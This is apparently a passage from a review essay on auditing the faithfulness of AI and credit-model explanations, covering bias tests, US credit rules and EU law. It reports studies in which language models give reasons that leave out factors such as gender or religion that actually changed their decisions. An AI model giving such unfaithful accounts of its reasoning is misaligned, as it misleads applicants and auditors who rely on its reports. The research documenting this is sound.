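
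Zhang and colleagues' identity test can also mislead. In one example, Helen does badly on the maths part of an interview, John does well and gets the job, and the model has to say who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and gave identity an importance of 0, but its answer changed under the identity test, so Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hidden demographic influence. The test swaps identity attributes between the two people. If it also swapped their names, the text would say that Helen did well, and an unbiased model that read it correctly would change its answer too.

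The test also compares answers by exact match, so it counts any difference in wording as a change. Another model was asked how many copies of a Roald Dahl story had sold, and answered "Not provided in the text". Its answer changed each time the researchers altered one of the ten paragraphs, and they concluded that it depended on all ten. But a change to "Not stated" would have counted as a different answer, even though it means the same thing.

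The score also depends on how the factors are grouped. When Zhang and colleagues merged BBQ's five factors into two groups, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794, although the models' answers and ratings were the same. An explanation specification for this kind of report should therefore list the factors, the replacements and the rule for deciding that two answers differ.

Replacing one factor at a time also misses factors that work together. Suppose a model approves applicants who have either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. Lowering either one leaves the approval in place, so both have a measured influence of 0, and a report that names neither gets a perfect score. Testing every combination of factors would reveal this, but as with SHAP, there are soon too many combinations to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to single changes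 in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They compare each case with real records that differ from it in up to two features, which also avoids unrealistic combinations. The choice of comparison cases matters, since *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the measured benefit of explanations depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single changed answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. The auditor should run the original input several times as well.

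The auditor also needs a placebo, for much the same reason as in the experiments with random heatmaps. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several options and name a fact that was missing from one they rejected. He then added such a fact to the rejected option and asked again. With three models and four options, this moved the choice towards that option more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). He found no clear difference for three other models, or for the first three with six options. The strongest result involved only the irrelevant sentence, which moved the choice more when he added it to the option the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. Without testing the irrelevant sentence, he could have credited the added fact with an effect that came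 partly from adding any sentence to the named option.

### What models leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. An auditor who tested only the cited factors would have missed the effect of gender.

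Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that models do not cite. A separate language model read some of the applications, without the decisions, and suggested factors that might matter. The researchers then made two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and set aside any factor that the tested model often gave as a reason. Five of seven models approved loans for women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than for men with otherwise matching applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision.

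Effects this small probably leave most individual decisions unchanged, so an auditor needs many applications to find them. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500. Their method found 85% of the hidden biases they planted in a model. But it can find only factors that the separate model generates, and some edits change more than the intended factor.

Newer models' explanations are more accurate on some tasks than on others. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each factor affected a model's answers and how often the model's explanations credited that factor, then correlated the two. As a remedy, the paper also tried removing everything the explanation did not credit and asking the model again.

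| Model | Questions with a hint, before and after | BBQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 0.73, 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.34, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.82 |

The hints were remarks that favoured one of the answers. Luo and colleagues kept only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, so the low correlations in the first column come from cases chosen as likely to expose omissions. Part of the large improvement in that column also follows from the method, which removes from the question any hint that the model did not credit. On BBQ, the improvements were within the margin of error.

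The remedy changes the decision to fit the explanation. A lender could use it to stop unreported factors from affecting its decisions, but an auditor who wants to know why the lender refused someone last month needs to test the original system. The remedy also doesn't correct explanations that report factors with no effect.

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and asked for a prediction and an explanation. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would say about a similar person. Seeing the explanation raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of their errors. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and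 kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

Written reasons are harder to check than scores, but they may also give an auditor more useful information. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes earlier comparisons in which models' written reasoning was a much better guide to their behaviour than feature attributions put into words.

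It is less clear whether models know anything about their own reasons that an outsider could not work out. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations removed slightly more errors (1.7 to 4.3 percentage points) than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether a given edit would change an answer. They found no sign of special self-knowledge, because each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

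As Karvonen and colleagues note, an auditor who can run the model does not need its predictions about the effects of edits. The model's stated reasons are most useful to her when they suggest a factor she had not thought to test. In one of the researchers' cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

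## Who should decide which explanation procedure is appropriate?

An auditor can test whether a lender's reported reasons affected its decision, but several reasons may pass that test, so someone has to decide which ones the lender must report. Legislators, courts and regulators have settled part of this question, and researchers disagree about who should settle the rest.

### Two accepted answers in US credit law

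Under Regulation B, lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender that uses a scorecard find those reasons in more than one way. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

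Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 80, and an applicant scores 55.

| | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 35 | 15 |
| Savings | 15 | 18 | 3 | 26 | 11 |
| Years in job | 10 | 22 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| Years at address | 10 | 19 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 55 | 81 | 26 | 91 | 36 |

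In this example, people who only just pass have modest incomes and savings and make up for them with long periods in the same job and home. If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces years in job and years at address, while the second produces income and savings. Both letters would be true, yet they would share no reasons. The commentary does not require the lender to choose its method in advance or to use the same one for every applicant.

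Both methods are special cases of SHAP. When a model adds up points, a factor's marginal SHAP score is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it in the background data. Income therefore scores −15 if the background is all applicants and −2 if it is the people near the pass mark, so the lender is choosing between two sets of background data. If the model does not add up points, the lender also has to choose how to divide the output among the factors, and the commentary gives no method for this.

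The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. A counterfactual rule might not qualify. If the applicant could most easily gain the missing 25 points by saving more, a counterfactual explanation would name only savings, which ranks third under the first comparison and second under the other.

The commentary is stricter about faithfulness. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender that took its reasons from a surrogate model would break the rule whenever the surrogate used a factor the real model did not. Conditional SHAP scores create the same risk, because they can be nonzero for an applicant's neighbourhood even when the model ignores it. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. If one fact,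 such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

This still leaves the lender a lot of freedom. It must not leave out a principal reason, but its choice of comparison group determines which reasons are principal. It also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can just state "length of residence", which is little help to someone who wants to reapply.

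In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a large set of guidance documents (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025), including some of its advice on how these duties apply to complex models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB also withdrew a later circular, CFPB (2023), which had noted that using such algorithms does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. But the commentary itself, including the accuracy requirement, was still in place in August 2026.

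### The procedure actually applied

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

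The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's actual assessment method differed from the one it described, it had to explain the difference. The ruling therefore requires explanations to be faithful. An explanation that follows a stated specification is not enough if the provider used a different specification for the decision.

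The ruling also settles part of the soundness question, because the Court said the explanation's main purpose is to help people express their point of view and contest the decision. A rule that mentions only things an applicant can change may help her reapply, but it can hide her best grounds for a complaint.

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept information about how far a change in the woman's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But many changes may lead to a different result, and the Court did not choose a ranking rule or specify which changes a provider has to report.

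Bob's letter to Alice correctly names a change that would have got her the loan, but it does not mention gender. The Court also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. On this reading, Bob would have to add a list of the data his model used. Alice would then learn that gender was an input, but Bob could still leave out that changing it alone would have reversed the decision.

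The judgment gives people less help with checking an explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the formula and values. The Court replied that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

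If a provider objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body decides case by case how much the person affected may see, and national law cannot rule out access in general. A refused applicant can demand a true explanation but will often depend on an authority to check it. Data-protection authorities can obtain all the information they need for their tasks, which could include the models, seeds and ranking rule for a rerun.

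### What the EU AI Act adds

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, developers of a high-risk system must enable the organisations that use it, such as a lender that buys a scoring model, to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted in Haufe and colleagues). The requirement does not prescribe an explanation method, a ranking rule or a test of faithfulness.

Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act apply from 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these uses include employment, education and access to essential services, and the requirements apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

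Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*). This covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, whereas the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 does not define the main elements, so the organisation explaining the decision has to select them. It does not mention faithfulness either, though an explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful.

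The consumer federation BEUC would narrow this choice by fixing the purpose of explanations. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that under Article 86 they must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is close to the purpose the Court of Justice identified.

The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX of the EU AI Act, which the amendment did not postpone, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were postponed. The Commission has also proposed changes to data-protection law, but these were not yet law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them in 2026.

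### When provider and recipient are opponents

All these laws leave the provider some choice among true explanations. In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that this choice defeats the purpose of requiring explanations after the fact. Their reasoning, on which Goethals and colleagues rely, is that there is no mathematically unique measure of how much each feature mattered to a complex model, so every method makes its own assumptions. A bank whose customer suspects discrimination has a reason to choose an explanation that cites other factors, and the customer cannot refute it because it is accurate.

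The scorecard example supports this argument, since the applicant could not fault either letter. But the lender can choose between them only because the commentary accepts two comparison groups. If the CFPB accepted only one, the lender would have no choice, even though neither comparison is truer than the other. The argument is therefore strongest when only the provider sets the rule.

What the recipient wants also matters. Although Bob's interests differed from Alice's, she could still learn from his letter how to get a loan, but it could not help her complain about discrimination. Goethals and colleagues add that having many possible explanations can benefit loan applicants even in a dispute, if the lender gives them several.

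### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid the problem by having organisations use models that people can read directly, such as short scorecards or small decision trees, for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely accurate one would be the model itself. Goethals and colleagues also want readable models to get more attention in high-stakes settings, and do not currently see a risk that explanations of them will be manipulated.

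Rudin's objection applies best to surrogates, which are meant to imitate the whole model. A counterfactual is much narrower: it concerns only one decision and can be exactly right. The stronger reason to prefer a readable model is that anyone who has it can work out the alternatives herself. If Bob had published a scorecard that gave points for gender, he could not have hidden those points through his choice of letter.

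A readable model still leaves a choice of explanation. The four-factor scorecard is about as readable as a model can be, yet it produced two different pairs of principal reasons. A provider can also choose between readable models, as the lender could have chosen between the model based on salary and the one based on area. Neither EU data-protection law nor the AI Act limits this choice, because, as Hinns and colleagues point out, neither restricts the type of model.

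Haufe and colleagues answer Rudin's side of the debate by arguing that simple models need interpretation too. In their Example A, the large negative weight on the second feature only cancels noise in the first. If the two features were independent, the same weight would mean that high values of the second feature were evidence against the target. Even someone who can see the whole model cannot tell which meaning is right without knowing how the features are related in the data. The same difficulty affects generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Haufe and colleagues accept that simple models can still make some tasks easier, for example by leaving fewer features to investigate.

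A model's size can also make it difficult to analyse. Biecek and Samek (2024) write in *Position* that as few as ten parameters can be enough to cause this difficulty, and that models in real use often have hundreds or thousands. They also warn that calling a model transparent can create the illusion that it is correct and free of bias.

These replies limit Rudin's case but don't defeat it. A regulator can tell whether a short scorecard gives points for gender by reading it. To find out why it does, she needs to know about the data, because a model may use gender to predict the outcome or to correct another input, as the hiring model did when it adjusted men's test scores.

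### One rule for a whole industry

If explanations remain necessary, a regulator or an industry could choose the procedure instead of leaving the choice to individual providers. Hinns and colleagues propose shared standards for high-stakes fields such as banking. A standard would cover the utility function, the changes an explanation may suggest, the types of model, the counterfactual methods and the form of the report. They argue that agreement is especially important because no single specification is correct.

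Goethals and colleagues want governments to lead the choice of explanation methods, partly because a few technology companies already hold much of the power over AI and would gain more by controlling its explanations. They want the people affected to have a say in which method is used for which kind of decision, and independent auditors to check the results. Since agreement will take time, they recommend that regulators first require providers to disclose their methods and settings, which would leave providers less freedom to keep changing them.

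The five counterfactuals for the 30-year-old loan applicant show how a standard could stop lenders from picking the scale after seeing the candidate explanations. Under the proximity rule, her letter mentions gender only if a year of age counts as more than about €2,828 of income. If a standard set the rate at €3,000, every lender would have to report the explanation that mentions gender. At €2,000, every lender would have to report the one about a permanent job.

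The main objection to a common rule is that a poor one would affect every lender's applicants. Suppose the applicant is refused by five lenders whose models all treat her the same way, and half of the ranking rules in use would reveal the role of gender. If the lenders chose their rules independently, there would be only a 3% chance that all five letters left it out, since $0.5^5\approx 0.03$. Under a common rate of €2,000, all five would leave it out. But this calculation overstates how well variety protects applicants under the present system, because it assumes that lenders choose their rules without regard to the results, when lenders with something to hide would all prefer rules that hide it.

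A single rule may also be unsuitable because people need explanations for different purposes. Haufe and colleagues argue that regulators and developers need different explanations. Biecek and Samek call the search for one best explanation method a fallacy, because methods measure different things and make different assumptions.

Neither Hinns and colleagues nor Goethals and colleagues propose one method for every situation, so this criticism affects them less than it first appears. A standard for each industry would not fully answer it, because even within lending, an applicant who wants to reapply needs a different explanation from one who wants to complain. A lending standard could instead set a rule for each question an applicant might ask, and require the lender to state which question each part of its letter answers.

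Haufe and colleagues find that current frameworks, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and a preliminary German standard on explainability, are too abstract to determine which method to use in a particular case. They suggest using interviews, questionnaires and panels to base requirements on what people need. They also want specialists from several fields to agree on each requirement, since nobody can formally prove that it captures what people meant. Agreement should make a widespread mistake less likely, but it cannot rule one out. For example, if a standard called for ranking features with SHAP, the rankings would still be unstable when the features were correlated.

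A lender that knows a standard's ranking rule in advance could also choose its model and define its features to influence the resulting explanations. It would still follow the standard exactly, so an audit of conformance would find nothing wrong. The standard that Hinns and colleagues propose would narrow this freedom by limiting the types of model, though a lender could still choose among the permitted ones. They also advise auditors to test how explanations change when parts of the specification change.

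Biecek and Samek distinguish explanations for lay people, which should be simple, from those for experts who look for faults in a model and may need several complicated methods. This suggests a further safeguard. Regulators could fix the rule for letters to applicants but let auditors use other methods without announcing them. For example, an auditor with access to the model could change the gender in a random sample of applications and count how many decisions change, whatever rule the lender has to use in its letters.
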